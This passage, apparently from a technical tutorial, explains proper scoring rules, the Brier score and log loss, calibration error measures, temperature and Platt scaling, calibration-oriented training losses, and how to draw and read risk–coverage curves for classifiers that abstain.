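| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1 to 4 | 0.300 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 to 9 | 0.100 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 9 to 99 | 0.090 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 99 to 999 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

The Brier score puts only 1% of its total weight on thresholds above 0.99, so a model can badly confuse 0.99 with 0.999 and its score will barely change. The score therefore gives very little information to someone who will use the model at an error penalty of several hundred. Log loss gives the same weight to every doubling of the error penalty λ, whether from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200, because 1/(t(1 − t)) dt equals dλ/λ.

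That weight near certainty is also the drawback of log loss. The log loss for a wrong answer is 4.6 at confidence 0.99, 9.2 at 0.9999 and infinite at 1. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.980, 0.9998 and 1. If the apparent errors are really mistakes in the test labels, a handful of them can dominate the average log loss, while the Brier score for each is at most 1. The Brier score seems safer when the error penalty is below about 10 and the labels may be unreliable. When the penalty is very high, it is better to use log loss, with clean labels and enough data to contain some confident errors.

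Log loss and the Brier score can disagree about which model is better. Suppose answers of a certain type are correct 90% of the time, and model A gives them a confidence of 0.99 while model B gives them 0.80. Compared with reporting 0.90, the expected Brier loss is 0.0081 higher for A and 0.0100 higher for B, so A scores better. The expected log loss is 0.144 higher for A and 0.037 higher for B, so B scores better. Either ranking can be right, depending on the user's threshold for accepting answers. A user with a threshold of 0.85 should accept these answers, but B's confidence would lead them to reject. At a threshold of 0.95, the user should reject them, but A's confidence would lead them to accept. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements between proper scores can persist even with unlimited data, because properness guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected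 score.

A designer who knows the likely range of penalties can set the weights to match. For example, putting all the weight on thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper, since confidences of 0.3 and 0.6 always receive the same loss. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score makes it strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel report that specialised scores have proved useful for evaluating forecasts but that few people have fitted models with them.

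#### Which probabilities the score uses

Log loss depends only on the probability given to the true class, so statisticians call it a local score. If the animal in the photograph is a cat, probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.20 and 0.10 for the other classes get the same log loss as 0.70, 0.30 and 0. The Brier score is 0.14 for the first set and 0.18 for the second, because it is lower when the remaining probability is spread more evenly among the wrong classes.

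With three or more classes, log loss is the only smooth local score that is proper, apart from rescaled versions of it. The reason is short. Suppose the loss is s(p) when the true class had probability p. If honest probabilities minimise the expected loss, then moving a tiny amount of probability from class j to class k can't change that loss to first order, so

q_j s′(q_j) = q_k s′(q_k).

With at least three classes, q_j and q_k can vary independently as long as they sum to less than 1, so q·s′(q) must be the same constant for all q. Only a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant satisfies this. With two classes, the two probabilities must sum to 1, so q·s′(q) only has to take the same value at q and 1 − q. The Brier score also meets this weaker condition.

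Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability given to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists, as Gneiting and Raftery report, preferred scores that give credit for near misses. Neither log loss nor the Brier score gives credit for predicting a class that resembles the true one. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi observe that mistaking a golden retriever for a Labrador differs from mistaking it for an elephant. In *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), they construct strictly proper scores that use a map of such similarities. They also prove that popular measures based on the distance between the top prediction and the truth are improper.

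*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that log loss is the only strictly proper score whose evidence ratios stay valid under repeated checking, which is a further advantage for anyone who monitors a model continuously.

#### Clipping

Software often avoids infinite log loss by clipping probabilities, replacing any below a small number ε with ε and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. In the threshold picture, this removes the weight from thresholds outside that range. The clipped score is still proper, but it treats all probabilities below ε as equal, and likewise all those above 1 − ε. A completely confident error has a log loss of 6.9 if ε is 0.001 and 34.5 if ε is 10⁻¹⁵, so two evaluations of the same model may differ only because their software has different defaults.

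Capping the loss instead of the probability is a mistake. Suppose the loss on any single case is capped at 6.9, the log loss for a probability of 0.001. If an answer has a 99.85% chance of being correct, reporting that probability gives an expected loss of 0.01125, while reporting a confidence of 1 gives 0.01036. Above a confidence of 0.999, raising the confidence still reduces the loss on correct answers but no longer increases it on errors. The capped score therefore rewards false certainty in the range where users who face high penalties for errors need accurate probabilities.

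### Ranking every right prediction above every wrong one

A proper score can give a wrong prediction a better score than a right one. Suppose a three-class model assigns probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first class is true. The prediction is correct, with a multiclass Brier score of 0.653. In another case, the model assigns 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and the second class is true. That prediction is wrong, but its Brier score of 0.520 is lower, and therefore better.

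Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out what it takes to prevent this. The requirement, called superiority, is that every correct prediction must score better than every incorrect one. With K classes, the Brier score of a correct prediction can be as high as (K − 1)/K, when the probabilities are almost equal. The score of an incorrect prediction can be as low as 1/2, when the model splits its probability almost evenly between the true class and one other. The two ranges overlap by

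(K − 1)/K − 1/2 = (K − 2)/(2K).

With K classes, the Brier scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap between 1/2 and (K − 1)/K. Adding a fixed penalty larger than the width of this overlap, (K − 2)/(2K), to every wrong prediction makes all wrong predictions score worse than all correct ones. For log loss the overlap runs from ln 2 to ln K, so the penalty must exceed ln(K/2). With two classes the overlap is zero under either score, and no penalty is needed. An earlier paper by Ahmadian and colleagues proposed a Brier penalty of (K − 1)/K, which is 4 times the minimum for three classes and 2.11 times the minimum for twenty.

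The penalised score is still strictly proper, because the penalty is a multiple of the zero-one score, which is proper, and adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper one. This holds only if a fixed rule assigns ties for the top class to a single class. If the software counts every tied class as correct, a model can avoid the penalty by giving all classes the same probability. When the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, equal probabilities give a better expected score than the honest ones once the penalty exceeds about 0.093.

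Superiority makes the score less informative. Any model with the right top class has the same expected penalty, whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.95, so a large penalty outweighs the part of the score that measures confidence. Ahmadian found an extreme case in the earlier paper's released code, where the Brier score was divided by the number of classes but the penalty was not. In the original units, the penalty for thirteen classes became 12, while the Brier score of a correct prediction is always below 1. The combined score therefore ranked models almost entirely by their number of errors.

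Ahmadian also tested whether the penalty makes the score better for choosing which saved version of a network to keep. On two ten-class image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen networks kept classifying slightly better on average as the penalty increased well past its minimum. This trend was indistinguishable from noise and did not recur in a test with forty-seven classes. The comparison meant to isolate the effect of superiority also failed, because the baseline had that property too.

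Superiority is of little use in a classifier that can abstain. In the opening example, the correct prediction had a confidence of 0.34 and the incorrect one 0.51. At a threshold of 0.80, the model would have withheld both, and the correct one was mostly luck. The penalty puts extra weight on choosing the top class, but abstaining well requires accurate confidence in that class.

### What the ten cases score

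The ten-case table has a mean Brier score of 0.210 and a mean log loss of 0.600. A model that gave the same answers but always stated 0.60 would score 0.240 and 0.673, so the varied confidences score better even though they are overconfident. Case 4, the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.88, contributes 0.774 of the total Brier loss of 2.100 (37%) and 2.120 of the total log loss of 6.000 (35%).

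Squaring the confidences, which left selective risk at a coverage of 0.5 unchanged, lowers the Brier score to 0.170 and log loss to 0.504. Proper scores thus respond to calibration as well as ranking. The identity from the first proof separates the two. Take all the cases with the same stated confidence c, and let r be the share of them that are correct. Putting r in place of q, their average Brier score is (c − r)² + r(1 − r). Averaging over all values of c gives

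mean Brier score = mean of (c − r)² + mean of r(1 − r).

The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero when stated confidences match observed frequencies. The second is the refinement loss, which is small when the model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Log loss splits in the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and c as the calibration loss. Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, does not measure refinement.

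To illustrate this with the ten cases, split them at 0.80 again and give every case the mean confidence of its group.

| Group | Confidence c | Share correct r | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.0121 | 0.16 |
| Below 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.0349 | 0.20 |

The two losses add up to 0.235. The original score of 0.210 is lower because, within each group, the higher confidences went mostly to correct answers, and grouping discards that information. Correcting the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.40 would remove the calibration loss of 0.035. Assigning the groups different confidences cannot reduce the remaining 0.20, which would fall only if the groups separated right from wrong answers better.

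Waghmare and Ziegel describe a further split, which weather forecasters use. If a is the overall accuracy, the refinement loss equals a(1 − a) minus the mean of (r − a)². The term a(1 − a) is the uncertainty, the score of a model that always states its average accuracy. The mean of (r − a)² is the discrimination, the improvement from telling cases apart. In the grouped example, the uncertainty is 0.24 and the discrimination is 0.04, so the refinement loss is 0.20. The model that always states 0.60 has no calibration loss and no discrimination, so its score is 0.24.

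A different split shows how much a better model could gain. Cases with the same stated confidence may have different true probabilities q, and the refinement loss is the mean of (q − r)² plus the mean of q(1 − q). The first part comes from giving the same confidence to cases that a model could have distinguished using the inputs. The second part remains even if the model states every q exactly. For example, in a group that is 80% correct, each answer might have an 80% chance of being correct. Then no model with the same inputs and answers could improve on the group's refinement loss of 0.16. Alternatively, 80% of the answers might be certain to be correct and the rest certain to be wrong, and then a perfect model could reduce the loss to zero. The confidences and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

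When the score covers only a model's confidence in its own answers, the uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy. A model that gets every question wrong and always states a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Two models that give different answers to the same input are predicting different events. Comparing them requires either reporting their accuracy alongside the score or scoring the full set of class probabilities, where the true label is the same for both models.

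## Training a classifier to give calibrated probabilities

The proofs for log loss and the Brier score assume a model that can output any probability for any case. But a network's design limits which functions of the input it can compute, and training lowers its loss on a finite set of labelled examples, not on the cases it will classify later. Either limit can leave the network badly calibrated, even when the loss is strictly proper.

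*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the first limit that holds even with unlimited data. A single number x is used to predict which of two equally common classes an example belongs to. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can't match these steps because it can only output an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(ax+b)). The curve with the lowest log loss has a ≈ 1.45 and b = 0. It predicts 0.75 at x = 0.76, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.85 at x = 1.2, where the true probability is 1. Setting a to 0 as well would give a perfectly calibrated constant prediction of 0.5, but with a higher log loss because it doesn't distinguish the classes.

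### When minimising a proper loss does give calibration

Błasiok and colleagues showed that, under a strictly proper loss, a trained model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function κ can lower its expected loss by changing each stated probability v to κ(v). If the event happens in a share r of the cases where the model states v, stating r minimizes the expected loss on those cases, so an adjustment helps only where r differs from v.

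No real network is perfectly calibrated, so the main theorem deals with small errors and gentle adjustments. For the Brier score, an adjustment adds some amount η(v) to each output v. The function η must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving v by 0.01 changes η by at most 0.01. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. The smooth calibration error is

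smCE = the maximum of E[(y − c)·η(c)],

where E is the average over all cases, c is the confidence, y is the outcome, and the maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. A good choice of η is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. Because η can't change abruptly, cases with nearly equal confidence count together. The theorem states that

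smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2·smCE.

Both halves follow from expanding a square. Adding η(c) to every confidence lowers the expected Brier score by 2E[(y − c)η(c)] − E[η(c)²]. The first term is at most 2·smCE and the second only reduces the gain, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, take the η that reaches the maximum, call that maximum s, and add only s·η(c). The gain is then 2s² − s²E[η(c)²]. Since η never exceeds 1 in size, this is at least s². (If an adjusted confidence falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only helps.)

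The ten-case table can serve as a small population. Setting η = −1 everywhere gives E[(y − c)η(c)] = 0.175, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. So smCE is at least 0.175, and some gentle adjustment must lower the Brier score by at least 0.175² = 0.031. Subtracting 0.175 from every confidence lowers the score by exactly this amount. Squaring the confidences, which is also a gentle adjustment, lowers it by 0.040.

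For log loss, the adjustment acts on the logit, ln(c/(1 − c)), and may move it by at most 4. Write pGap\* for the largest possible reduction in log loss and smCE\* for the matching calibration error, which is never smaller than smCE. The bounds become

2(smCE\*)² ≤ pGap\* ≤ 4·smCE\*.

If no such adjustment lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002, for example, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

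A model can thus be far from the true probabilities and still be nearly calibrated, as long as no gentle adjustment to its outputs would reduce the loss much. A deep network can make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so training that finds all of these improvements produces calibrated outputs. Logistic regression can't make the adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for training that adds a penalty of μ to the loss for each unit of model complexity. If an adjustment adds at most one unit, the model that minimizes the penalized loss has a smooth calibration error of at most √μ. They acknowledge that applying this to networks trained by ordinary gradient descent is a heuristic.

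### How networks become overconfident or underconfident

The theorem concerns the loss on new cases, and the second limit, finite data, makes that loss differ from the training loss. Guo and colleagues described this in the image classifiers of 2017. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new images, and its greater confidence increases the loss from each one. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its test log loss began to rise after epoch 250, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Choosing the final network by accuracy therefore meant choosing an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were those with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

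Many current image networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent architectures on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and found this in all three. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similar confidence), at 0.094 against 0.038. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

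An underconfident classifier could also lower its test loss simply by raising all its confidences. This underconfidence plausibly arises because modern training recipes often hold confidence down on purpose instead of minimising plain log loss. Base language models, by contrast, are trained to minimise plain log loss, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that all those it tested were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. It attributes this to stopping training before the test loss rises, whereas people who train classifiers watch the error rate and often continue past that point.

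### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration leaves the network unchanged and fits a small correction on labelled cases held out from training. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, is for two classes. It converts the network's raw score z to the probability 1/(1 + e^−(az+b)), with a and b chosen to minimise log loss on the held-out cases. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, works for any number of classes. It divides all the raw scores by a single parameter, the temperature T, before the softmax, so T above 1 lowers confidence and T below 1 raises it. With two classes, this is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

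Fitting T takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the held-out cases and store its raw scores and the true labels.
2. Pick a trial value of β = 1/T, and compute both the average log loss and the log loss that the model's own probabilities predict.
3. If the actual loss is higher than the predicted one, the model is overconfident, so lower β. If it is lower, raise β.
4. Keep halving the range of possible values until β is precise enough.

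Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of β, so this search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The one dangerous case they identify is when the network makes no mistakes on the held-out cases. The best temperature is then zero, and every confidence becomes 1. This usually means the held-out set was too small. Requiring T to be at least 1 keeps the temperature from falling to zero, but it also makes it impossible to correct an underconfident model.

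If the ten-case classifier has two classes, the best temperature is about 1.66. It lowers the top confidence from 0.98 to 0.91 and the confidence of case 4, the confident error, from 0.88 to 0.77. Log loss falls from 0.600 to 0.569. But mean confidence is still 0.70, compared with an accuracy of 0.60, because two-class temperature scaling never lowers a confidence below 0.5 and only one of the four least confident cases is correct. Platt scaling, with "correct" as the positive class, can give confidences below 0.5. With a ≈ 1.38 and b ≈ −1.46, it lowers mean confidence to 0.60 and log loss to 0.50. Both results are optimistic because the methods were fitted and scored on the same ten cases.

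Temperature scaling usually calibrates real networks well with its one parameter, T. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full matrix of weights and has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also never changes the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear correction with this property. With three or more classes, however, it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 starts with a higher top confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but at T = 0.5 their top confidences become 0.51 and 0.63.

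### Choosing when to stop training

The usual defence against overconfidence is early stopping, which means measuring the loss on validation data after each pass through the training set and keeping the version with the lowest loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, argue that this picks the wrong version. The validation loss is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which reach their lowest points at different times, so the version with the lowest total minimises neither. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-10, the refinement loss was still falling after the calibration loss had begun to rise.

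Their remedy rests on the same idea as the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues. The calibration loss is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the outputs would remove, and the refinement loss is the rest. Since a correction after training can remove the calibration loss, training should focus on reducing the refinement loss. After each pass through the training data, the designer fits a temperature on the validation data. The designer then keeps the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling and applies its temperature. That version may have a higher loss than others before scaling.

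Berta and colleagues trained two networks ten times each on three image datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the test log loss of networks chosen by ordinary early stopping, and choosing the version by its loss after scaling lowered it further. Choosing the version this way also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller datasets were noisy. Stopping at the highest accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after scaling. Berta and colleagues suggest watching the validation Brier score to avoid fitting a temperature after each pass, because it is less sensitive than log loss to changes in calibration.

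They also mathematically analysed a simple case, a linear model with two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. The direction of the model's weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the vector's length determines its confidence. Training doesn't necessarily produce a length that suits the direction. Temperature scaling changes only the length, and one value of T removes the calibration loss completely. Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but the analysis helps explain why adjusting a single number corrects so much of their calibration error.

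### Changing the loss

Another approach is to train on a loss that discourages overconfidence. Label smoothing mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over the classes. With K classes and a small constant ε, the target for the true class becomes 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and the target for every other class becomes ε/K instead of 0. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the true class and γ is a constant, so examples the model already gets right with confidence count for less. Inverse focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 + p)^γ, so those examples count for more.

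None of the three is proper. The table shows, for two classes, which probability minimises each expected loss when the true one is 0.9.

| Loss | Formula | Best statement when the truth is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −ln p | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p) | 0.86 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 − p)² ln p | 0.69 |
| Inverse focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 + p)² ln p | 0.98 |

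Label smoothing and focal loss make a model underconfident even with unlimited data. They can still help a network that would otherwise be overconfident, because the two errors partly cancel, though how much depends on the network. Under label smoothing, the prediction that minimizes expected loss is (1 − ε)q + ε/K, where q is the true probability, ε is the smoothing strength and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of 0.99 leads to a prediction of 0.901.

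Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, compared these focal losses with two based on selective prediction. The first is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the loss on accepted cases over all confidence thresholds. As a training loss it is again a weighted log loss. If G is the share of cases whose confidence is no higher than this one's, the weight is

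−ln(1 − G).

A case in the middle of the confidence ranking has weight 0.69 and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6, because a highly confident case remains among the accepted ones at almost every threshold. Zhou and colleagues consider such large weights at the top wasteful, since the order of very confident cases matters little. In their loss, the weight rises the same way up to a chosen confidence and then stays constant. They also estimate G from smoothed bins instead of by sorting, so that gradient descent can use it.

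The averages below come from their results for four networks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and two on Tiny-ImageNet, before any post-hoc correction. Their focal loss used γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

| Training loss | ECE, CIFAR-10 (%) | ECE, CIFAR-100 (%) | ECE, Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Accuracy, all ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.7 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 85.0 |
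| Focal | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 84.7 |
| Inverse focal | 3.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 85.4 |
| AURC | 2.2 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 83.7 |
| Capped AURC | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 84.4 |

Focal loss improved calibration in four of the ten comparisons with log loss, and inverse focal loss in none. The capped loss improved calibration in all ten but lowered accuracy in seven, by up to two percentage points. The temperatures that Zhou and colleagues fitted afterwards were below 1 for focal loss, which means its confidences were too low, and above 1 for inverse focal loss, which means its confidences were too high. This agrees with the calculation above, but Zhou and colleagues describe focal loss as producing overconfidence and inverse focal loss as producing underconfidence.

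### Training-time methods against a later correction

A fair comparison of loss functions applies temperature scaling to every network first. Zhou and colleagues did this using class-wise ECE, which averages the calibration error over all classes. On CIFAR-10, focal loss started at 1.06% and log loss at 0.60%, but both were at 0.54% after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, both ended at 0.19%. After scaling, the capped loss was still better on CIFAR-10, at 0.40%, but it was barely ahead on CIFAR-100, at 0.18%, and had no lead on Tiny-ImageNet. Berta and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2021, that changing the training loss can improve calibration before post-hoc correction but not after.

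Another option is to train the correction along with the network. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) add the temperature, or a more complex correction, as an ordinary part of the network and give it a slower learning rate than the rest. They train the whole network to minimise log loss on the training data, with no cases held out. In tests with a 101-layer network on three image datasets, the joint versions generally matched or beat the post-hoc ones, except that post-hoc matrix scaling did better on CIFAR-10. Most differences were within the variation between runs. The simplest joint version adds no parameters and only slows learning in the network's last layer. It performed about as well as the others, so joint training's main advantage is convenience, though it also saves labelled data.

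Temperature scaling can't match a better model when the outputs don't reveal why the probabilities are wrong. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) studies short lists of if-then rules that summarise a large collection of decision trees. If a rule's probability is just the observed share of a class among the training cases it covers, a rule covering five cases, all of one class, gets a probability of 1. A rule covering five hundred such cases gets the same probability, so temperature scaling has to treat the two alike. Obregon instead smooths the probabilities while building the rules, and relies more on the original trees when a rule covers few cases. On six datasets, this gave better probabilities on every measure used than an earlier rule-extraction method followed by temperature scaling. A post-hoc correction improved the new probabilities further, so the two approaches can be combined.

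The other weakness of a post-hoc correction is that it is fitted to one set of data and can make calibration worse on different data. Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean ImageNet images from 0.094 to 0.016 with temperature scaling. But for EVA, another recent network, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 on images corrupted at the two highest of five severity levels. Without the correction, EVA was underconfident on clean images, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy when corruption lowered that accuracy. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that would have offset the drop in accuracy.

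### Small models trained directly on a proper score

Much of this evidence comes from image benchmarks. A newer test comes from small models that answer multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions about a document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) surveys this group, which includes models that return a decision with a probability in a single pass, without writing text. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, built at the software company Softplan to route court communications to the right office. The model has about 116 million trained parameters and can answer "none of these".

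For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, the training loss is a strictly proper sum, log loss plus the Brier score. Antunes and colleagues combined the two to correct confident mistakes strongly without letting a few wrong labels dominate. Some similar models use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples an option and receives a reward. One such reward is y − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the sampled option and y is 1 if that option was right and 0 if not. The average update is then

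Σ p_a(y_a − p_a)∇ln p_a = Σ (y_a − p_a)∇p_a = −½∇Σ (p_a − y_a)²,

where the sum is over options and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is half a step down the Brier score. When the right answer is known for every example, training on the score directly gives the same average update without the noise of sampling.

Training with the strictly proper loss did not calibrate the model. On new synthetic documents, its multiple-choice answers had an average confidence of 0.865 but an accuracy of 0.678, and the ECE was 0.188. A temperature fitted on a separate set lowered the average confidence to 0.698 and the ECE to 0.033. For yes-or-no questions, which the model answered almost perfectly, the correction raised the ECE from 0.012 to 0.030. On a public dataset of short requests with four options each, the temperature fitted on synthetic documents nearly doubled the log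 loss, from 0.123 to 0.232. A designer therefore needs a separate temperature for each type of question, fitted on cases like those the model will be used for.

A later version, trained on real legal documents, had an ECE of 0.011. But its labels came from another AI classifier, so the figure measures how well the model's probabilities match that classifier's answers, which may be wrong.

### Checking the result

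A reliability diagram is the standard picture of calibration. It groups cases by confidence and plots the share correct in each group against the group's mean confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each group holds, so a wild point may rest on three of them. ECE condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy in group b − mean confidence in group b|,

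where n_b of the n cases fall in group b.

The result depends heavily on the grouping. The table gives the ECE of the ten cases for three groupings, with the original confidences and with their squares. The first two rows use the same groups in both columns.

| Grouping | Original | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Cases 1–6 and 7–10 (two bins split at 0.75) | 0.175 | 0.077 |
| Cases 1–5 and 6–10 (two bins split at 0.80) | 0.175 | 0.024 |
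| Bins of width 0.05 | 0.361 | 0.350 |

With either pair of wide bins, the original model is overconfident in both bins, so the gaps add up to the overall gap of 0.175. Squaring then looks like a moderate or a very large improvement, depending on where the bins are split. With narrow bins (ten for the original confidences, which run from 0.5 to 1), squaring seems to do almost nothing. No bin then contains both a right and a wrong answer, so ECE equals the mean absolute error, the improper score that rewards complete certainty.

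The measured expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the width of the bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin, which makes the ECE too low. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer cases, so the share correct varies more by chance and can make the ECE too high. For example, in a bin of 50 cases that are each 80% likely to be correct, the observed share typically differs from 0.80 by about 0.045. With bins like this, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about that size. More data reduces this chance variation but doesn't remove it, so a difference of one percentage point between methods is hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases per bin.

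Even when computed exactly, with unlimited data and no bins, the ECE can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, half are wrong, and it gives each one a 0.5 probability of being right. Its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 0.499 for the right answers and 0.501 for the wrong ones, its ECE rises to about 0.5, though no user would notice the change. The smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.0005, because η can hardly differ between 0.499 and 0.501. Błasiok and colleagues point to fast methods for estimating the smooth calibration error from a sample.

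Log loss and the Brier score on test data are also safer than ECE for comparing models, because they are strictly proper. To isolate calibration, Berta and colleagues recommend measuring how much recalibration lowers the loss, which needs no bins and works for any number of classes. The designer should fit the recalibration on one set of cases and measure the drop in loss on another. If the drop is close to zero, that kind of recalibration no longer helps much, though a more flexible kind might. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) covers other metrics.

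For a model that abstains, errors in confidence matter most near the threshold, and an average over all cases can hide them. To check for these errors at t = 0.80, we can compare mean confidence with accuracy among cases with confidence between about 0.75 and 0.85. About 250 such cases are enough to detect a gap of 0.05, since the standard error of the accuracy is then about 0.025.

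## Drawing and reading a risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, showing the error rate at every threshold. It helps a designer choose a threshold, or compare models before choosing one. A designer who already has a threshold can instead check the model's calibration around it.

### From a list of confidences to a curve

Drawing the curve takes four steps:

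1. Run the model on labelled cases that it did not see in training, and record each confidence and whether the answer was correct.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Accept them one at a time. After k of the n cases, coverage is k/n, and selective risk is the number of errors so far divided by k.
4. Plot the n points.

The table does this for the ten cases. Its last column gives the risk for the best possible order, with all six correct answers first.

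| Cases accepted | Coverage | Newest answer correct? | Errors so far | Selective risk | Risk in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
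| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The curve ends on the right at the ordinary error rate, 0.40. The threshold of 0.80 used so far gives the point at coverage 0.5 and risk 0.20. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the accepted cases would be a random sample at every coverage, and the expected curve would be a flat line at 0.40.

The curve falls at the fifth, sixth and eighth cases because any correct answer after the first error lowers the average error rate. Accepting more cases raises the risk only if their error rate is above the average so far. If a model sorted cases by their true probability of being correct, each new case would be at least as likely to be wrong as the ones before it, and the expected curve would never fall. A short fall may be chance, but a long one on a large test set suggests that some of the most confident answers are wrong more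 often than the answers ranked below them.

Chance affects the left end of the curve most, because the points there are computed from few cases. The first point is always 0 or 1. The ten-case model makes no errors in its first three answers, but a model with a true error rate of 63% would also get three in a row right one time in twenty. If the true risk is r, the measured risk after k cases has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/k). On a test set of 10,000 cases with a true risk of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points at full coverage. If the true risk is also 1% at a coverage of 0.01, where 100 cases remain, the standard error is one percentage point, as large as the true risk.

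Cases with tied confidence need an ordering rule, because sorting software often leaves tied rows in file order. Suppose a model gives all ten cases a confidence of 0.60, and the file happens to list them as in the table. The software would then draw the same curve as above, even though this model cannot rank the cases. Averaging the curve over random orders of the tied cases avoids this and gives the flat line at 0.40.

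### Reading off one point

Two common summaries use a single point on the curve. Risk at fixed coverage is the selective risk at a chosen coverage, such as the risk of 0.25 at a coverage of 0.8 in this example. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest coverage that keeps the risk within a limit. Each matches one of the three goals described earlier and is the right figure for a user with that goal. But both ignore the rest of the curve, and the ranking of two models may reverse at a slightly different coverage.

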